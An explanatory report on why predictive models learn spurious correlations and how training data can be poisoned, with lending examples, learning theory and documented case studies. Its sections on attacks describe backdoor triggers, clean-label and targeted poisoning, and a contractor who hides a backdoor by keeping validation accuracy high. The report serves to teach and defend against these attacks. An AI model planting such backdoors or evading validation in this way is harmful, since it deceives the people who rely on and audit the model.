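# Data poisoning and spurious correlations in predictive models

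## What does a model learn from data, and how can that be corrupted?

A predictive model is a program that learns from examples to classify, score or forecast. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, email services to filter spam, and hospitals to read X-rays. A training procedure, rather than a person, produces the model's decision rule by searching for the one that best fits past cases, so the quality of the rule depends on the quality of those cases. If they contain a pattern that will not last, or one that somebody planted, the procedure can build it into the rule as easily as a sound pattern. A separate problem arises after training, when someone alters the input to a finished model to make it give a wrong answer.

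### Learning from past loans

Take a lender with an archive of 10,000 old loans. For every loan the archive holds *features* (income, debts, missed payments and so on) and a *label*, which says whether the borrower defaulted. The lender sets aside 2,000 loans at random as a test set and trains on the other 8,000, the training set. Training means choosing, from some family of possible rules f, the one with the lowest average loss:

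L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the features of loan i, yᵢ is its label, and n is the number of training loans. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is; in the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Minimising the average loss over the training loans is called empirical risk minimisation, which *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) credits to a 1991 paper by Vladimir Vapnik. "Risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the training set stands in for the whole population. After training, the lender computes the same average on the test set, mainly to catch a model that has memorised its training loans without learning general patterns.

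Nothing in the formula concerns reasons. Suppose the lender built its archive by merging two files, and most of the defaulted loans came from the collections department, whose software stamped an obsolete product code on each record. The (invented) counts are these:

| | Has the old code | Lacks the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 1,700 | 300 |
| Repaid | 200 | 7,800 |

Say that a sensible rule using income and debts gets 15% of the loans wrong. A rule that looks only at the code gets 500 wrong, or 5%. Empirical risk minimisation prefers the code. (Real models often lean on such cues even when a sounder rule would fit about as well, partly because the cue is easier to learn.)

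A random split puts the code into the test loans in about the same proportions as the training loans, so the code rule scores about 5% error there too. With 2,000 test loans, the standard error of that figure is roughly half a percentage point. A bigger test set would shrink it further, but the figure would still only measure error on archived loans. New applicants have had no contact with the collections department and none of them carries the code, so the rule predicts repayment for everyone. If a fifth of them default, the error is 20%, which is worse than that of the rule rejected in training.

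The archive comes from a distribution P, and the model in use meets a distribution P*. A test set from P estimates the expected loss under P, but the lender cares about the expected loss under P*, and a larger test set does not shrink the gap between the two. Any difference between P and P* is a *distribution shift*. Lenders almost inevitably have one, because an archive of granted loans has no repayment records for the applicants they refused. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes models that give correct predictions for the wrong reasons, a flaw that "goes undetected by standard validation techniques". The effect is named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. No number of further tests with the same trainer in view would have exposed this. The equivalent of removing the trainer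 is external validation, which here would mean testing the model on another lender's loans.

### When is a correlation spurious?

The average accuracy hides the problem, but it is visible in the table when the loans are split by code. Ye and colleagues use that kind of split to define spurious correlation formally. Each training example (x, y) has a label y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious correlation ⟨y, a⟩ is an association between the two in which the same attribute value occurs with more than one label. Each pair g = (y, a) defines a group, and the loan archive has four. The code rule is right on every loan in two groups and wrong on every loan in the other two. The two failing groups make up a twentieth of the archive, so the rule's average accuracy is 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Training can leave this uncorrected because the average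 weights each group by its size.

The code predicts default rather well in the archive, so "non-predictive" in the definition has to mean that the attribute does not fully determine the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that this leaves out the worst case. If every defaulter had the code and no repayer did, the code would fully determine the label and the definition would no longer apply, although the model would have even less reason to learn anything else. In their own definition, somebody decides which features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature is spurious, however strong it is.

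The drawback of that repair is that the data alone no longer determine what is spurious. Lenders may disagree, for example, about whether a borrower's postcode is relevant to default. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the later and larger version of the first survey, explains that these features are called spurious because their link with the label tends to change when real-world data shift, which is the practical reason to care about them. For a predictive model, probably the most useful test is that a correlation is spurious if it holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation.

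Such correlations have two origins, according to Steinmann and colleagues. Some exist in the world. For example, people in one town may really have defaulted more often in the archive years because a factory had closed. Others, like the one involving the product code, come from the way someone collected the data. More careful collection would have removed the product code correlation, but even a perfectly faithful sample of those years would still contain the town correlation.

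### Poison as a second source of data

So far every record has been genuine. To describe records that are not, statisticians use a model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The training data come from a mixture of two distributions,

(1−ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean source, Q is the contaminating one and ε is the share of contamination. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) spells out the mechanism: for each record, nature tosses a biased coin, then draws from P with probability 1−ε and from Q otherwise. Nothing here requires an attacker. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists causes that run from a curator's mistakes to deliberate data poisoning. When an attacker does choose Q, ε is the *poison rate*, and a rate of 3% in a file of 10,000 loans means about 300 false records.

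The loss that training minimises splits in the same proportions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write it, for a model with parameters θ, as

L_ε(θ) = (1−ε) L_P(θ) + ε L_Q(θ)

They study language models, but the split holds for any model trained by minimising an average loss. The lender wants L_P to be low, but training lowers the weighted sum. When ε is small, the second term sometimes hardly matters. But if the false records fall where honest ones are rare, a flexible model can fit both, learning whatever Q contains while L_P barely changes.

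Huber's attacker is fairly weak and can only add records, without seeing the honest ones. Kamath focuses on a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it. Even one record can corrupt the result of a careless method. Among 100 applicants, a single invented income of 10 million raises the average income by about 100,000, and a larger invention raises it further, without limit, while the median hardly moves. For n records from a normal distribution with variance 1, the error of the median under this stronger attack is at most of the order of 1/√n + ε. Only the first term shrinks as the sample grows, so collecting more data at the same poison rate does not reduce the ε term.

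Learning theory gives a similar lower bound on error for classifiers. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* cites the known result that no procedure can guarantee an error rate of α once the share of malicious examples reaches α/(1+α), however many examples there are. To guarantee an error of 5%, the malicious share must therefore be below about 4.8%. If 3% of the examples are poisoned, no procedure can guarantee an error below roughly 3.1%. These limits apply to the worst possible adversary, and a less skilled attacker may do far less harm. However, an ordinary training procedure may have an error well above the bound.

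In this notation, poison enters through Q, while a spurious correlation is already part of P. Removing every false record sets ε to zero but leaves the product code in the lender's archive. Both flaws also affect the test set. If the lender splits a poisoned file at random, about 3% of the test loans are false as well, and a model that has learned the false pattern is scored as correct on them.

### Three routes, and what separates them

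A predictive model can therefore go wrong through a spurious correlation, through poisoning or through *evasion*, in which someone alters an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. For example, a loan applicant might move debts to an account the lender does not check, then apply. Evasion changes only the new input, so it can happen even when the training data is clean.

Spurious correlations, poisoning and evasion differ in whether anyone intended the error and whether the change came before or after training. A spurious correlation is normally an accident that was in the data before training. Poisoning is a deliberate change made before training, and evasion is a deliberate change made afterwards. Intent matters because an attacker can adapt to a fix. Once the lender deletes the product code, it will not move to another field, but an attacker who learns of a filter can look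 for records that pass it.

Researchers have mostly studied accidental flaws and deliberate attacks in separate literatures. The standard classification of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in their own *Adversarial Machine Learning*, similarly exclude natural distribution shift. The separation is convenient but a little artificial. Steinmann and colleagues treat poisoning as a spurious correlation that someone induced on purpose, which is close to a literal description of at least one type of attack, the backdoor.

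### Classifying the attacks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists three broad goals: disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, and extracting private information from it. This report does not cover the third goal, because it concerns the information a model leaks more than the errors it makes.

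An *availability attack* by poisoning raises a model's overall error. A saboteur who swaps the labels "repaid" and "defaulted" on enough old loans may make the lender's model too inaccurate to use. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call this kind of attack indiscriminate poisoning.

Integrity attacks are narrower. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker wants errors on particular cases and correct answers elsewhere. For example, a fraudster might plant records so that one planned loan application scores as safe. In a *backdoor attack*, the planted records share a trigger. Suppose a crooked broker adds loans whose amounts all end in 37, each labeled "repaid". If the model learns the link, any later application for such an amount gets a good score. The broker needs access to both the training data and the new application, and Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor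 attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both. Evasion attacks also violate integrity, but they require control of only the new input.

Whether testing can reveal an attack depends on the attacker's goal. A clean test set, with no false records, will expose a successful availability attack because the errors are widespread. It will usually miss a backdoor, since few honest loans end in 37, and a targeted attack, since the chosen application is not among the test cases. External validation would have caught the product code, but it misses these attacks too unless the other lender's data happen to include the trigger. Cinà and colleagues describe a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer and keeps its accuracy on ordinary cases high so that it passes the customer's validation.

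A *white-box* attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. This is often unrealistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about these and can at most query the model and read its answers. A *grey-box* attacker is in between, and might know the type of model but not its parameters. Keeping these details secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model and use that model to design an attack on the real target. Most black-box poisoning works this way, according to Cinà and colleagues.

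Attackers also differ in what they can alter. In a label-flip attack, they can change only labels. Others can change both features and labels. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker controls only the features, and every altered example still has a label that looks correct. This is perhaps the most natural case in lending. Outsiders cannot edit the repayment record, but a ring of fraudsters could take out small loans with carefully chosen features and repay them all. Each record would be true, so checking labels against bank statements would not reveal the attack. The NIST list also includes control of the model's parameters and of the training software's source code.

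### From malicious errors to deep networks

The study of deliberately bad data began well before deep learning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) traces the theory of malicious errors to work by Leslie Valiant in 1985. It contrasts this with the gentler model of Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, in which each label flips at random with the same probability. Michael Kearns and Ming Li developed the malicious case in 1988. The NIST taxonomy lists their work as an early instance of evasion, which is odd because the errors they studied were in the training examples. In 2004 two groups, Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek, showed how small changes to a message could get spam past a linear filter. Researchers later attacked the training data of security software, targeting generators of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and spam filters in 2008, and Barreno and colleagues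 drew up an early framework that separated evasion from poisoning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found that an attacker can construct misleading inputs using a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in input. Szegedy's group did this to deep networks for image recognition. The result drew so much attention that, as Tekeste and colleagues complain, several recent surveys date the field from 2014.

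## Why do models rely on spurious correlations?

A model comes to rely on a spurious correlation only if the training data contains the correlation and training produces a rule that uses it. Sometimes the spurious feature is the best predictor in the data, so no learner could do better. But models often use the spurious feature even when another feature predicts the label perfectly, which needs a further explanation.

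### How the correlation gets into the data

The most familiar source of spurious correlations is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the feature and the label. For example, borrowers with old cars may default more often because low income causes both. Giving poor households new cars would remove the correlation between car age and default without helping anyone repay.

Biased selection of cases can create a correlation or even reverse one. Suppose half of all loan applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a guarantor, and the lender refuses everyone who has neither. Of the borrowers with both, 4% default, compared with 12% of those with only a high income and 6% of those with only a guarantor. High-income borrowers in the archive then default at an average rate of 8% and low-income borrowers at 6%, because every low-income borrower had a guarantor. If the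 archive has no field for guarantors, a model will learn that a low income is a good sign, even though it is a bad sign among all applicants. If the lender had also accepted the people with neither, and 20% of them had defaulted, the low-income rate would have been 13%.

*Leakage* means that a feature reveals the answer, usually because somebody recorded it after the event. The lender's obsolete product code is an example. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) mentions X-ray models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it.

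Past decisions can also change the outcomes recorded in the archive. For example, the lender's staff might phone every borrower who misses a payment and agree a new schedule, and this might work so well that these borrowers default less than the rest. A model trained on the archive would then associate a missed payment with lower risk. If the lender stopped phoning people with good scores, borrowers who missed payments would lose the help that had made them safe. Every record in the archive is accurate, and the features and labels alone don't distinguish this case from the other three.

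### When the shortcut is the best rule available

A standard test case is Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A simplified version shows why even an ideal learner would use the background. Half of the pictures show waterbirds and half landbirds, and 95% have the matching background. The bird's shape alone identifies it 90% of the time, independently of the background. The pictures then divide as follows:

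| | Background matches the bird | Background does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape points to the right bird | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Shape points to the wrong bird | 9.5% | 0.5% |

A water background is 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird, so seeing one makes the odds of a waterbird 19 to 1. Seeing a waterbird's shape makes the odds 9 to 1. The two clues are independent for a given kind of bird, so their odds multiply to 171 to 1 when both point to a waterbird. When the background is water but the shape looks like a landbird's, the odds of a waterbird are 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. The best classifier therefore follows the background when the clues disagree, which means its prediction always matches the background.

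This background classifier scores 95% on pictures like the training data, 50% when the backgrounds are balanced, and 0% on mismatched pictures. A rule based on shape would score 90% on all three. Yet the learner has made no statistical error, because no other rule has a lower expected loss on pictures from the same source as the training data. The background rule's accuracy equals the share of pictures with matching backgrounds, so even after a small distribution shift it is more accurate than the shape rule, as long as that share stays above 90%.

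*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression models have a trade-off between reducing reliance on a spurious feature and reducing test loss. Some reliance can therefore improve predictions on data like the training data.

### When a better rule was there to learn

Now suppose that shape always identifies the bird, so a learner could use shape, ignore the background, and never be wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether neural networks find such rules. A neural network is a model made of layers of adjustable weights. It is usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

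Shah and colleagues ranked features by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use them. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate across five bands of the feature's values, it needs four. They then built datasets with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had essentially no effect. This held even with 249 banded features. The networks could learn the banded features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was missing.

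The same thing happened with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and each picture in the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful cue.

In one of their experiments, a model could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature but 100% using any one of the banded features. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings. Unlike in the bird example, this reliance is a statistical error, and it lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set.

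Shah and colleagues call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Their datasets are artificial, and applying the result to natural data requires assuming that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) offers some support for this assumption from medical and other images. In those images, spurious features did harm only when they were easier to learn than the real ones, and networks learned them early in training.

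### Why the first feature keeps the others out

Learning the easy feature first would matter less if training then moved on to the harder ones. One reason it may not is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The effect comes from the loss that most classifiers minimise. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a model output f(x), the margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^−m), and it falls with m at the rate

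1/(1 + e^m)

This rate is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5. Once the model classifies an example confidently, the example therefore has almost no further influence on the weights, regardless of which feature made the model confident. After a network has learned to use the background, 95 of every 100 bird pictures do almost nothing to help it learn shape.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formalises this by defining one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. In a small demonstration, a network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane at first learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points made it just possible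 to separate them with a straight line, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did. This supports the explanation, because such a penalty keeps confidently classified examples contributing to training. Starvation can be useful, however, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant one still holds when the model is used.

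The five mismatched pictures in every hundred still influence training, and in principle the network could learn about shape from them. But a large model can instead fit them by memorising each one. When a linear model can fit all its training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the *max-margin classifier*. Up to scale, this is the model with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

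An invented example shows how a preference for small weights can make a model rely on background instead of shape. Suppose the training set has 95 matched and 5 mismatched pictures, and shape is right every time. Shape enters the model as +1 or −1, and background, which fills most of the picture, as +10 or −10. Each picture also contains a detail found in no other, with a strength of 10. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A classifier that uses background can fit the 95 matched pictures with a weight of 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the sum. The mismatched pictures then score −1, but a weight of 0.2 on each one's unique detail raises its score to +1, which adds 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The total is 0.21, compared with 1 for shape alone. The classifier with the smallest sum mixes these clues and gives background 4.5 times the influence of shape.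 It fits every training picture but gets every new mismatched picture wrong.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports the same pattern in a linear task where a stable feature perfectly predicts the label. The trained model classified most examples by the shortcut and overfitted the rest. Its final training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a general condition for when a max-margin classifier relies on a spurious feature. The condition depends on how large the weights on real features must be to fit the minority alone, compared with fitting all the data. If the minority needs much smaller weights, the classifier must rely heavily on the spurious feature, but if the two sizes are about equal, it can hardly use that feature.

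### Do larger models rely on shortcuts more?

A larger model has more room to memorise exceptions, so one might expect it to rely more on spurious correlations. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this when they gave rare groups extra weight during training, so that each group counted equally. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. Widening the network reduced its average error but raised its worst-group error above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit every training example.

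Sagawa and colleagues explain this reliance by counting how many examples each rule leaves for the model to memorise. A rule based on the background leaves only the minority examples, while one based on a noisy real feature leaves a fixed fraction of the whole training set, which is a larger number if the minority is small. Giving rare groups extra weight does not help a large linear model, because once the model can fit every training example, the max-margin classifier is the same whatever the weights. They prove that the worst-group error can then reach two thirds, against less than a quarter for a small model. The proof assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, which is extreme, but their simulations show the same effect at 9 to 1. The effect disappears when the groups are equal in size, and larger models then do better.

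This result depends on how the models were trained. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without the extra weights, worst-group error was poor at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Pham and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, larger models never did worse on the worst group across several families of image and language models. Larger models often did better if they had first been trained on other data (*pretrained* models). On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) also found that larger pretrained models generally did better, but only with a suitable method of balancing the classes.

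Model size alone does not seem to cause reliance on spurious correlations. Spare capacity makes exceptions easy to memorise, while pretraining probably makes the real feature easier to use. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the training method.

### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Most of the theory above either treats the network as linear or describes only where training ends. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network through training from the start. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, since each is +1 equally often under both labels. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in a share 1−λ of cases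 (the majority) and its opposite in the remaining share λ (the minority). The other d−3 numbers are random.

The network has two layers of weights, trained together by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step. Earlier work showed that without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR from roughly d times a power of log d examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume small starting weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough network, large batches and a minority share λ much smaller than 1/log d. They prove that after about as many examples as XOR alone would need, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows.

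The proof shows where the shortcut gets its lead. The third number correlates with the label by itself, so the gradient acts on its weight w almost at once. Each step adds an amount of the order of

η(|w| + θ)

where η is the learning rate and θ the size of the starting weights. The XOR weights can grow at a similar proportional rate, but the θ term in their case is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they start far behind. At this stage nothing suppresses them. Later, the shortcut gives the majority examples a large margin γ, and this multiplies the growth of the XOR weights by roughly e^−γ, much as in gradient starvation.

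The condition on λ is restrictive because it requires the minority's share of the data to shrink to zero as d grows. If λ stays fixed, the calculation suggests that the shortcut stops growing when the margin reaches log((1−λ)/λ). For λ = 5%, that margin is log 19, so the network's confidence matches the true odds of 19 to 1, and the minority examples still have some influence. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, several neurons learned XOR around step 500 and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other neurons kept the shortcut.

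In an idealised analysis of a single neuron, XOR catches up at a rate of 2λ(1−λ)·log((1−λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share of the data. The rate is about 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the wait is roughly three times as long for the smaller one. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave open a full proof for fixed λ. They also train on fresh batches, so their network cannot memorise examples. A network that sees the same few exceptions repeatedly may memorise them and never make the switch.

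### Should a model ever use a non-causal feature?

A feature can be useful for prediction without causing the outcome. Doctors use symptoms to diagnose diseases, although symptoms do not cause them. The fact that a background does not make a bird a waterbird is therefore not enough reason to remove it. Part of the disagreement over which correlations to remove is about the meaning of "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 287 publications and found several overlapping standards. A correlation was acceptable if it generalised to new data (44% of publications), was relevant to the task (36%), did no harm (28%) or was one a human would use (18%). A reliable symptom can meet all four standards.

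The argument for using only causes rests on a mathematical result. If the process by which the causes produce the label stays the same everywhere, while all the features may change by any amount, a predictor built on the full set of causes has the lowest possible worst-case error. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this helps in practice on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they sorted the features by their likely relation to the label. In the diabetes task, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They trained models on one population and tested them on another. In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were more accurate on both populations than models using only the causes. Adding known effects of the label to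 the causes also improved accuracy on the new population.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets hardly test the theory. In the three they examined, many non-causal features kept nearly the same relation to the label across populations, while several supposed causes did not, perhaps because of hidden confounders. They then simulated a case in which the relation does change. The label is

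y = ax + s·br + noise

where x is the cause, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all features won. When s was −1, the model with only x won. With a single r, independent of x, some algebra gives the break-even point. The excess squared error is proportional to (1−s)² for the model that uses r and to s² for the one that ignores it, so using r pays as long as s stays between ½ and 1, that is, as long as at least half of its effect survives.

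The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and they put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods. Whether these methods help depends on how far the relation will shift, which cannot be read from a causal diagram alone. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give the example of a skin cancer model that is moved to patients with a different skin tone. One symptom changes with skin tone and another does not, and dropping the stable one wastes information. If nobody knows which symptoms are stable, a few labeled cases from the new patients can help identify them. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that n such cases can identify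 the better set of features only if the difference in error is at least of the order of 1/n. Causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, because large shifts produce large differences in error.

A model can sometimes even relearn what an unstable feature means in the new setting without any labels. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that this can work if the stable and unstable features are independent for a given label, as shape and background are in the original bird example. Suppose that shape is still right 90% of the time in a new set of pictures, but only an unknown share m of backgrounds match the bird. Among the birds that shape classifies as waterbirds, the share with a water background is then 0.9m + 0.1(1−m). If that share is 14%, m must be 5%. The model should then reverse the predictions it makes from the background, which will again be right 95%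 of the time.

Removing a spurious feature can also lower a model's accuracy, and some groups may lose more accuracy than others. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), Khani and Liang analyse a case where this can happen even though the real features determine the label exactly. Accuracy can fall because training without the spurious feature assigns different weights to the remaining ones.

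The lender can easily rule out the product code, but a postcode is harder to judge. It may keep predicting default for years, but even then people could object that using it is unfair to those who live there.

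## Which models have been caught relying on spurious correlations?

A model may score worse on new data because the new cases are harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that it relied on a spurious correlation. Changing only the suspected cue gives better evidence. One of the most famous cases probably never happened, and many other well-known cases lack this evidence.

### A horse, a tank and a husky

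The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that was caught relying on a spurious correlation more than a century ago. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes showing the horse cards with numbers that it had to tap out with its hoof. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. In another experiment, Pfungst and the horse's owner each whispered a number to Hans, who had to add the two. He got 29 of 31 sums right when the men knew the total, but only 3 of 31 when neither did.

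Pfungst then looked for the cue. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered correctly 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders were less conclusive, because in more than a third of them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He did well in those doubtful tests, so anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as the owner did, would have concluded that Hans could answer about half the questions without seeing anybody.

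The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could get Hans to answer correctly or incorrectly at will by making or suppressing this movement. Stopwatch measurements for two of the questioners confirmed that the jerk usually came before Hans stopped tapping, although the results for his owner were much less clear.

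No version of the tank detector story leads back to a first-hand report. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network was perfect on the researchers' own photographs but no better than chance on new ones, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects some two dozen versions, finds that they contradict one another on almost everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War. In some versions the tank pictures were taken in sunshine, and in others the network responds to the time of day or to how a laboratory developed the film.

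The earliest printed version in the collection is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who themselves called it a legend. It may have grown out of a real project. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered hearing a talk on such a system at about that time and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to the essay, people turned his question into a statement of fact as they repeated it. This is plausible but unproven, and either way the legend is not evidence that any model failed.

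A more recent example is also starting to be misreported. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. It was meant to tell wolves from huskies, but they trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model and 12 mentioned the snow. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow, though some of that change may come from hearing the same questions twice. By 2017, as the essay on the tank legend points out, an article was presenting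 the classifier's reliance on snow as an accident.

### Shortcuts in text, photographs and search data

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an unplanned shortcut in a standard classifier trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of online discussions. Message headers and author names often reveal which group a message came from, but they have little to do with religion. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out messages. On new web pages split evenly between the same two subjects, it reached 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then removed many of the unreliable features by hand and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

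Web pages differ from discussion messages in many ways, so the shortcut may not explain all of the original drop. But the two classifiers differed only in which features they could use, so the gain of almost 12 points is good evidence that the removed features had hurt accuracy. The classifier that did worse on the web pages had scored higher on the message collection, so someone choosing by those scores would have picked it.

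The photographs in PASCAL VOC, for years a leading image-recognition competition, also contained a spurious cue. Its organisers gathered pictures automatically from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a watermark in about a fifth of the horse pictures and showed that one classifier was using it. Removing the watermark from a horse picture made the classifier much less confident in the label "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

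This is strong proof that the model relied on the tag, since only the tag changed. How much the tag contributed to the model's accuracy is less clear, because four fifths of the horse pictures had none. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the model's decisions by the parts of the picture that mattered most, they found that it also recognised horses by their riders and by the wooden hurdles of riding events. The classifier used Fisher vectors, a method that deep networks have since displaced. They also tested a deep network, whose predictions hardly changed when the tag was removed. However, it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square, and changing the padding strongly affected its predictions.

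In language, the best-known case is natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For the main training collections, paid workers read the first sentence and wrote the second. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, which should make the task impossible. It was right about 67% of the time on one collection and 53% on another, when guessing would be right roughly a third of the time. It could do this because the workers had fallen into habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction.

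That experiment shows a flaw in the data, but a model that reads both sentences might not rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore retested leading models of the time on only the examples that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong. Accuracy on the larger collection fell from around 85% to around 70%. The models had probably been relying on the same patterns, though the remaining examples may also have been harder for other reasons.

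Google Flu Trends was a public forecasting model that, from 2008, used the number of searches for certain terms to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Google had chosen those terms from about 50 million candidates because their history matched 1,152 data points from official flu records. With so many candidates, some will match by chance and others because people search for them in winter. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. After a revision, it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from two-week-old official figures was more accurate.

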